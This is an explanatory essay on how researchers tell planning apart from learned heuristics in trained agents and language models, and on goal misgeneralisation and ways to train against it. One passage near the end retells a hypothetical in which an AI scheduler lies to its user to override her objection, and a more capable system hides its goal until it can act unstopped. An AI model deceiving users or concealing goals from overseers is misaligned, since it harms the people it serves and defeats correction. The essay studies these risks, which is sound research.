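In another task, a fixed routine kept the agent from noticing the change in one attempt, like the rat that never discovers the free pellets. GPT-5.5 had to build a login service, but a hidden setting would prevent the service from starting. In the first attempt described here, the agent launched the finished program, read the error and fixed the problem. In the other, it assumed the program worked because the build had succeeded, so it only checked that the file existed and never saw the error.

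Limited ability is the hardest explanation to separate from a heuristic. The maze researchers also hid parts of the maze until the agent came near them. GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both retraced their steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. Their written reasoning was mostly about the current position and hardly ever mentioned earlier moves. The researchers suspect that the models lacked training on similar problems, and treat the failures as limits of capability. But choosing each move from the current position alone is also a fixed rule that ignores evidence about what works. The two explanations predict the same behaviour unless the same model uses its memory of earlier moves in a comparable task.

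## What network internals show about planning and heuristics

Success can be as hard to interpret as failure, because a lookup table can match a planner on any finite test. A longer test makes a table less plausible, because a network has limited room to store one, but the network could still be using a set of rules that each cover many situations.

A few such rules can be enough to produce an exact answer. Suppose a network has to work out 226 − 68. The rough sizes of the numbers trigger one rule that favours results between 150 and 180 and another that favours results between 120 and 160. The final digits trigger a third, which favours results ending in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three, so the network gets the right answer without subtracting.

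Researchers can sometimes tell whether a network is planning or relying on heuristics by looking inside it. A planner has to represent something about the future, such as a later move, and use it to choose what to do now.

### Reading a plan and changing it

The usual first step is to train a probe, a small classifier like the one that found a rough map in the grid-world agent's activity. But a probe that predicts a network's later actions does not show that the network is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, although counting in twos requires no plan.

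Hanna and Ameisen set two causal conditions for planning in a language model. The model's representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, and must also cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to that word. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later. This would meet only the first condition, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

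Researchers tested models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the internal features that represented the planned word made models less likely to choose "an" correctly. Multiplying those features by five in cases a model had got wrong made it much more likely to choose "an", while multiplying random features did not help. These results are good evidence of planning, though only one word ahead.

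A probe can also mislead an experimenter about how to change behaviour. *Represented but Not Used* measured how often agents failed to act on information in their own activity. In a small grid, the probe identified the best move while the agent chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model. The agent chose the best move when the probe did not identify it in less than 2% of states. Yet shifting the activity along the direction the probe read had small and inconsistent effects on the agents' choices.

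The researchers had more success when they learned how a model's activity naturally changes as one action becomes better than another, and reproduced that change. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in the simulated shop from 0.358 to 0.452. *Represented but Not Used* gives a practical reason to test interventions separately, because the best direction for reading information may not be the one the network uses.

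### Planning in Sokoban

The most complete evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in model of what its actions would do. They counted the agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

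Probes trained on the network's activity predicted, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes were far more accurate than probes trained on the board alone. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues also watched these routes develop. In some levels the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate, as expected if the network was using the time to search.

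For the intervention, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They altered the agent's activity to represent that it would never use the short route and would take the first step of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the range of success rates across the network's three layers.

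| What the intervention changed | Using the probes' directions | Using random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90.1% to 98.8% | 27.8% to 33.7% |
| A box's route | 56.2% to 80.6% | 4.1% to 31.5% |

The plans therefore affect what the agent does. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same design in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found a plan that predicted actions about 50 steps ahead. That agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute before it pushed a box.

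Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the planning procedure. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one value for every square of the board. They identified 59 that stored planned paths. When they erased what those channels had carried over from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the path channels' larger effect is not just due to there being more of them.

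The network builds a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another can develop. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after the researchers multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4. This change would be unlikely to help a network that had only learned a collection of responses to familiar layouts.

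These networks are well suited to both planning and the study of planning, because they repeat the same calculation several times before each move and each square has its own place in memory. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a more ordinary network that played Sokoban, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Chess moves that the network finds and then rejects

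Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, because these were more likely to require look-ahead.

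The researchers replaced the network's activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered board. The effect was unusually large at the square the player would move to next, after the opponent's reply. Replacing activity there in one of the later layers reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

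In a second experiment, the researchers changed just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how much information passes between squares. They set to zero the one governing the flow from that future square to the square of the immediate move. This lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. They also trained a probe that predicted the player's move after next with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

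These results establish look-ahead along a single line of play, in positions chosen because they require it. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network could process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several alternative lines. How it did so varied greatly with the position.

A chess network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. Using Jenner and colleagues' methods, they found that look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. The network also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97.0%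 of the puzzles this estimate was higher for the correct move than for the one the network chose.

Most of the rejected moves began a line that sacrificed material, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network's later layers had learned a general preference for safe play. They altered the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference was sometimes useful.

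The network was trained to imitate the results of the search program, but those results did not favour these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on the puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. The network had apparently applied a rule that worked in ordinary games to positions where the rule failed. Its moves were worse than the probe results would have led an observer to expect, so someone who saw only the moves would have underestimated its ability to look ahead.

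Conversely, an agent equipped to predict the future can succeed without predicting it well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, gave simple control tasks, such as swinging a pole upright, to agents built around a learned model of their environment. Some agents that learned from images earned high rewards although their models predicted poorly even a few steps ahead.

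Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested what the prediction model contributed to one agent, TD-MPC2. They removed the parts that had learned directly which actions and situations were rewarding, then planned with the prediction model alone. Performance dropped sharply in two of the three image-based tasks, so the removed parts had been compensating for the model's errors.

### Arithmetic with thousands of small rules

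The subtraction example at the start of this section simplifies three rules from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). They studied how four language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, answer short arithmetic problems. By swapping activity between prompts, they found a set of components that accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each operation.

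Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. Many neurons followed simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it made numbers in that range more likely as answers. They could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to one or more such patterns. There are about half a million additions with a result no greater than 1,000, so the model cannot have used a separate neuron to store each answer.

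Two kinds of intervention supported this account. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. When they chose neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular sum, they needed to switch off far fewer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. This held at every stage of training they examined, so the rules had not replaced an earlier method.

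The main weakness is that people chose the categories, so the list could be missing a procedure that nobody thought to look for. A neuron counted as following a rule if its activity overlapped enough with what the rule predicted. Llama3-8B also reads each number up to 1,000 as a single unit, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads digits separately might learn something closer to the column method taught in schools.

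Later work allows for both kinds of calculation in one model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests which of several explanations best predicts how models compare quantities. Its results favour heuristics but do not rule out exact computation, and it says the two may coexist. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons handle symbols, word problems and code. It cites evidence that models solve word problems by forming an abstract representation of the operation and then computing the answer. A model could therefore use a general procedure to recognise that a problem requires subtraction, and a collection of rules to subtract.

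### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The models trained on Manhattan taxi rides gave good directions despite having learned a faulty map. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a similar problem in physics. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error).

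Newton's law says that the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A model that had learned this law should need little further training to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues gave the model some examples of forces, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. Three did not include distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

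They preferred this method to a probe because a network's activity may contain several possible descriptions of the world, and a probe cannot show which one the network uses when it learns something new. In experiments with the board game Othello, models asked to reconstruct the board often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves right. This suggests that the models had kept the information that training required and lost much of the rest.

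A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced part of the orbit model's failure to its design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, with no indication that neighbouring bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and varied how many earlier positions the network could see.

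| Positions visible to the network | How well a probe recovered the force (R²) | How well a probe recovered the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions seemed to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, while one given two positions seemed to calculate forces. The ellipse-fitting network made more accurate long-range predictions.

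Fitting an ellipse is another possibility besides using a law of physics or a jumble of rules. It is compact and general, but works only while planets follow ellipses. If a spacecraft fired its engine, a network that continued the old curve would predict the wrong path, whereas one that calculated forces could in principle allow for the thrust. Liu and colleagues expect force-based networks to cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but present this as speculation. Their evidence also comes from probes, which show that forces can be read from the network but don't establish that the network uses them.

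### The retargeting test

Bush and colleagues changed the route their Sokoban agent planned to take but left its goal alone. A retargeting test changes the goal:

1. Find the internal activity that represents the goal.
2. Alter it to represent a different goal, leaving the agent's surroundings and instructions as they were.
3. Run the agent from several starting points, including some where the direct route to the new goal is blocked.
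4. Compare its performance with how well it pursues the same goal when given it in the normal way.

If a planner reads its goal from one place, changing the goal there should redirect all its behaviour, including its detours. A single change to an agent that relies on many separate rules, each with the old goal built in, should disrupt only some of its responses.

The Sokoban network would be a good subject. Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that mostly represent the locations of targets, and the network builds its paths partly backwards from those locations. In a proposed experiment based on their results, an experimenter would move a target in these channels but not on the board, and the agent should then try to push a box onto an empty square. The experimenter might have to repeat the change at every step, because the agent keeps seeing the real target.

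The closest existing result comes from a study by Lindsey and colleagues, recounted by Hanna and Ameisen, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model represented the word "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led up to it. When the researchers changed this representation, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the earlier words to fit. It thus pursued the new goal competently, although the goal was only a few words away.

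Hanna and Ameisen found much less of this planning in Qwen-3 models. Larger models often identified a rhyme ahead of time but rarely shaped the line around it. When the researchers steered the models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, some planning appeared, and it increased with model size.

Passing the test shows that a system stores its goal separately from the means of reaching it, but doesn't prove that the system plans. A thermostat passes, since turning its dial from 20°C to 25°C redirects its heating to the new temperature. Step 3 blocks routes to test whether the system can also find new ways to reach the goal.

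A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the experimenter may have altered a copy of the goal that the network does not use, or only one of several copies. The second mistake would be easy to make with the grid-world agent, whose choices seemed to depend on information spread across layers.

### Two kinds, or two ends of a range?

Researchers disagree about whether optimisers and heuristics are different kinds of thing. The best argument that they are is that they handle new situations differently. Suppose an agent may have to reach any of 10 places from any of 50 starting points. A collection of fixed responses needs up to 500 entries, and learning 300 of them does not help the agent with the 301st. A planner needs a map and a procedure for finding routes, which it can combine to plan a journey it has never made.

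On this view, storing more responses does not gradually turn an agent into a planner, because it still lacks a planning procedure. The Sokoban results support this argument, since strengthening one kind of weight improved the agent's planning across a board 16 times the area of those it had trained on. The arithmetic models had no comparable part to adjust, because each rule mainly affected the sums that fitted it.

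The best argument for a range between heuristics and optimisers is that rules can depend on more and more of the context. A simple rule sends an agent towards keys. A more specific rule does so only when a door is locked, and another only when the agent also needs something behind the door. Each added condition makes the agent's behaviour fit the consequences of its actions more closely, and there is no obvious point at which a collection of such heuristics becomes an optimiser.

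Planning can also be compressed into a fast response. The search program behind Leela examines many continuations before it recommends a move, and the network learns to predict that recommendation in one pass. Jenner and colleagues found that the network does look-ahead of its own during that pass, without running the search program, so its response is more than a stored reaction.

Planners also contain heuristics. In the Sokoban network, the weights that continue a path straight ahead are stronger than those that turn it, so the agent tends to turn only when it cannot go straight. This shortcut helps guide the search. In Leela, by contrast, the preference for safe play conflicts with look-ahead and sometimes overrides it.

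Optimisers and heuristics seem more like two distinct kinds when we compare parts of a network, and more like ends of a range when we compare whole networks. A procedure that extends paths across any board differs in kind from a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180. But one network can contain both, and labelling the whole network an "optimiser" or a "heuristic" would not predict which part will determine its next action.

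The relative influence of planning and heuristics can change even when the weights do not. When Sandmann and colleagues restored Leela's external search program, the engine recovered the correct moves that the network had rejected, provided it had enough time to search. It needed more searching when it started from the final layer's preferences than from those of the layer before. On puzzles the network already solved, the final layer's preferences helped.

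## How each pattern produces goal misgeneralisation

An agent can go to the wrong place competently whether it plans its route or follows learned rules. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes real agents that made the same kind of mistake as the imaginary maze agent that headed for red objects instead of doors. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to dodge enemies and obstacles and reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies but usually ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

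### Goal misgeneralisation and capability failure

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it appears to pursue a different reward, while still acting capably. In slides on the same work, they cause a capability failure, or loss of competence, in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the images the agent sees.

To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of an agent's path. One assumes the agent is pursuing a goal, and averages over possible goals. The other assumes it is a "device", which responds to what is in front of it without a goal, and averages over possible devices. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if reward is low and the agent explanation makes the path more probable than the device explanation does.

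They tried this on paths they had scripted in a grid world. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Path | −log probability, as an agent | −log probability, as a device | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

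The method separates competent paths from incompetent ones but, like maximum entropy goal-directedness, it can't distinguish a planner from a lookup table. The devices' only input was the kind of square they were facing, so the method would classify a table as an agent if it listed one move for every position and those moves led to the old goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for any learning system. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally. The model must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a better prompt or a little further training would get it to do the task. If an agent ran past a coin because it could not learn to recognise coins in unfamiliar places, that would be a capability failure under this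 definition.

One of their examples shows both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose the wrong order, the agent followed that bot around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe each penalty.

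This agent adapts how it keeps up with its partner but does not respond to the results of following it. As with an animal that seeks warmth, the classification depends on which goal the observer specifies.

### Coins, keys and a wall that isn't solid

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels. The reward was correct, since the agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Training on varied levels taught the agent to handle many obstacles, but could not teach it to look for the coin, because the coin was always at the end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably.

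Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. The agent trained with the original algorithm scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it had been collecting misplaced coins only by running into them by chance.

In Keys and Chests, an agent moves through a maze collecting keys. Each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

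The two parts of the CoinRun agent learned different things. The actor chooses actions, and the critic guides the actor's training by estimating how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic seemed to associate reward with being next to the end wall.

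The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

### One failure with two possible causes

A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin may have a habit of pressing "right", plus some rules for jumping over things. It may instead be an adaptive optimiser that seeks the far right of the level, or the end wall, by whatever route is available. Any of these agents would do well in training and miss the coin in testing. The permeable wall test is evidence against the end wall being the actor's goal, but it doesn't distinguish a habit of moving right from flexibly seeking the far right, because either agent would pass through the wall.

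The table extends that experiment. Langosco and colleagues ran the test in the first row, and the rest is a thought experiment.

| Change to the level | Habit of pressing "right" | Optimiser seeking the far right | Optimiser seeking the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end wall becomes permeable | Goes through | Goes through | Stays at the wall |
| The only way past a barrier begins with several steps to the left | Stays at the barrier | Goes round | Goes round |
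| The "left" and "right" buttons swap | Moves left | Changes buttons and goes right | Changes buttons and goes to the wall |
| The agent starts on the right, and the end wall is on the left | Goes right | Goes right | Goes left |

The barrier and the swapped buttons test for flexibility, and the other two changes help identify the goal. Langosco and colleagues' agent had no memory and saw one image at a time, so the whole detour should fit on the screen, and the agent could not have noticed that the buttons had changed. Shah and colleagues' agent had a memory, so it would be a better subject.

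An agent that passed both flexibility tests would be an adaptive optimiser with the wrong goal, at least for changes of these kinds. Its developers should expect it to find new routes to the end of the level if they block the old one. An agent that stayed at the barrier would probably be following a heuristic, provided a little extra training showed it could make such a detour. Failing only the swapped-button test would be weaker evidence of a heuristic, since the agent would have had no practice at working out what its buttons do. Such an agent would resemble the thermostat, which copes with changes in the room but not with a change in what its signal does.

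Keys and Chests has the same ambiguity, but one detail suggests a heuristic. The game shows collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them again. No action could achieve this, so the agent seems to have been responding to the sight of a key rather than the result of its moves. However, an optimiser that mistook the display for part of the maze might do the same.

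### Evolutionary traps

*Ecological and evolutionary traps* (2002) describes how organisms can become trapped by their evolved responses when humans suddenly alter an environment and once reliable cues no longer go with good outcomes.

Newly hatched sea turtles are a well-known case. They usually emerge at night and, according to *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*, innately tend to head for the brighter horizon, which on a natural beach is the one over the sea. On a developed beach, street lamps and buildings may be brighter. In *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026) examined records of 1,048 nests in Florida from which hatchlings had emerged. At 377 nests (36%), at least five hatchlings had left tracks that strayed from the path to the sea.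 Some tracks led to roads, car parks and storm drains. Hatchlings strayed more often on nights with little moonlight, when lamps stand out more.

The turtles resemble the CoinRun agent with a habit of moving right. Heading for the light worked because the sea lay in the same direction, just as moving right worked because the coin was on the right.

Other traps look more like the optimiser with the wrong goal. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes gannets that learned to follow fishing boats and eat discarded fish. The birds change their movements to track the boats and get the fish they are after, but the fish are poor food for their chicks. They are unlikely to stop, because they would have to learn to avoid something that keeps rewarding them. Animals also fail to learn when a mistake kills them or when they never see its result, as when a frog lays eggs in a pond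 and leaves before the pond dries up.

These works don't compare animals with models. That comparison is made here, and it has limits. Natural selection has no intended goal, whereas a developer does. Artificial light also makes it harder for hatchlings to keep to a constant direction, so some wander, which is closer to capability failure. Developers can retrain a model, while a species has to wait for selection. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* notes that selection against such harmful behaviour should be strong, and that urban moths have evolved to be less sensitive to light. But it adds that a trap may persist even as a population collapses if the animals' use of the cue is canalised.

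People can also repair the cue instead of changing the animal. Many insects lay their eggs on asphalt bridges because the surface reflects polarised light as water does, and lamps placed at the water's surface can draw them back to the river. Similarly, developers could make a trained model's working environment resemble its training environment again, for instance by restoring an error message the model relied on.

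### Training that selects one policy over another

In the CoinRun experiments, nobody knew in advance which policies the network might learn. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built competing policies into a language model and observed which ones reinforcement learning favoured.

The researchers used multiple-choice science questions, each labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The labels were unrelated to the content, and the same questions appeared under both. The researchers wrote example answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under A and refuses under B, while Bob does the opposite, so each has a switch-like reaction norm with the label as its cue. Every answer begins with the character's name, so it was clear which policy the model was following.

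Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on equal numbers of examples from two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each about half the time. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same kind of question labelled B fell from 0.40 to 0 because the model now almost always answered as Alice. Training on label B instead made the model answer as Bob and refuse questions labelled A.

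Barzdukas and colleagues explain this as a reweighting of existing policies. Suppose the model's behaviour is a mixture

π = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + … + w_Nπ_N

where each π_i is a fixed policy and w_i is the probability of following it. The weights come from adjustable scores η_i by the softmax formula, w_i = exp(η_i) / Σ_j exp(η_j). If r_i is the average reward that policy i earns in training and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture, training by gradient ascent changes each score at the rate

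w_i(r_i − r̄)

Policies with above-average training reward gain weight and the others lose it, until only those with the highest reward remain. If Alice and Bob start with equal weight, and Alice gets 60% of A questions right while Bob refuses them all, the average reward r̄ starts at 0.3. Alice's weight then rises at an initial rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. The formula does not include behaviour on label B.

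If Alice's weight is w, accuracy should be 0.6w on label A and 0.6(1 − w) on label B. As w goes from 0.5 to 1, accuracy on A should therefore rise from 0.30 to 0.60. The published rise, from 0.40 to 0.63, is smaller. The researchers attribute this to measuring accuracy at temperature zero, which exaggerates small imbalances in the mixture. In preliminary tests at temperature 1, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

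They also prove that when several policies earn the highest reward, those that start with more weight pull further ahead. This fits well with another of their experiments, in which they labelled questions with years and built three policies that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions rewards the 2025 and 2026 policies equally, but the fine-tuning data had contained three times as many examples of the 2025 policy. After training, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time. Further training on 2026 questions moved it to the 2026 policy, but it still refused every question labelled 2027. A developer who kept updating such a model on recent work would fix each failure only after it had happened.

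The fine-tuned model could answer the questions under either label, and its final accuracy on label A was close to Gemma's 65.1% before any of this training, so this failure is not a loss of ability in the ordinary sense. As with hidden reaction norms, training selects a norm by its value in one environment, and the norm's values in other environments come with it.

The experiment cannot show how often this happens naturally, because the researchers supplied the policies, labels and refusals. They call it an existence proof. They also varied the artificial features one at a time. The drop to zero occurred in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the labels. When the language of the model's reasoning replaced the names, the model still occasionally answered questions it should have refused. Barzdukas and colleagues found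 it hard to remove several artificial features at once. The open question is whether an ordinary model contains separate policies of this kind before reinforcement learning starts.

### Whether a flexible optimiser is more dangerous

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous than capability failure, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents. The sphere-visiting agent is a small-scale example. It scored far below zero by competently pursuing the wrong goal, when doing nothing or acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

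Comparing competent failures with incompetent ones does not show that an adaptive optimiser is worse than a heuristic, because a heuristic can also fail competently. The sphere-visiting agent, for example, did its damage by sticking to a rule about whom to follow, and an agent that adjusted to its penalties would have stopped following.

A particular risk with flexible optimisers is that they may work around attempts to correct them. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's meetings in restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. A scheduler with a fixed rule might suggest a restaurant again, and she would notice and overrule it. The scheduler in their story gets round her objection by telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus, and she agrees to go. They also describe a much more capable system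 that hides its goal until it can act without being stopped. These cases are hypothetical, and Shah and colleagues say that their most extreme one is quite implausible as written.

Against this, real models often fail in ways that serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is systematic and how much is erratic. They ran the same model on the same task many times and used the decomposition

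error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has an error of 9, all from squared bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Errors were also more incoherent in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, although accuracy was about the same. This suggests that the pattern isn't explained by harder questions needing more reasoning alone.

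Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. They had only imitated single steps, and a system trained on the results of its own long attempts might be more consistent.

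Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure and their choice of tasks limit that conclusion. Error-incoherence is the proportion of error due to variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 50 to 2 and variance from 50 to 8, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The tasks also had clear right answers and, in the researchers' view, well-specified training objectives. The researchers acknowledge that where the objective is badly specified, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models become more capable.

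The measure also does not separate optimisers from heuristics. If a CoinRun agent always runs past the coin, its error is almost entirely bias, whatever the cause. Turtles that head steadily for a lamp behave systematically without any planning.

Systematic and erratic failures call for different precautions. If 1,000 copies of a model each do one task a day and each fails at random 1% of the time, about 10 fail every day. Rerunning those tasks will usually fix them, unless the failure was to delete something that nobody can restore. If all the copies instead share a rule that fails on 1% of days, such as certain public holidays, all 1,000 fail together on those days and none fail on the others. The average number of failures is the same, but rerunning the tasks does not help. However, developers can reproduce the holiday failure once they know about it, whereas a random failure may never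 appear in their tests.

On this evidence, an adaptive optimiser with the wrong goal could lead to the worse outcome, because only it can be expected to find ways round safeguards. But it is not necessarily the more likely source of harm. A simple rule in a capable system can cause serious and systematic damage, and the models that Hägele and colleagues measured made many of their mistakes inconsistently.

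### Training remedies

The most direct remedy is to train on situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes require different behaviour. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere in the level. In another of their games, agents needed shields while monsters were present and could then concentrate on collecting apples. Agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw the monsters disappear and kept collecting shields in longer games, but those trained on 100-step episodes did not.

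A little variety in training isn't always enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. Developers also have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and any of them might matter later.

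*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find the important situations automatically. It first shows why ordinary training can miss them. A distinguishing level is one where an agent can lose reward by pursuing the substitute goal, and α is the proportion of such levels in training. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most α on average. Real training stops at a policy whose average reward is within a small distance ε of the best possible. If α is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, training may stop at an agent with the wrong goal.

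Their alternative uses regret, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible score on a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Regret is the gap between the highest expected reward possible on a level and the agent's expected reward. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains to minimise that regret. If a mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary will choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for cheese. Choosing levels by low score alone would work less well, because the adversary could pick unsolvable mazes, where regret is zero.

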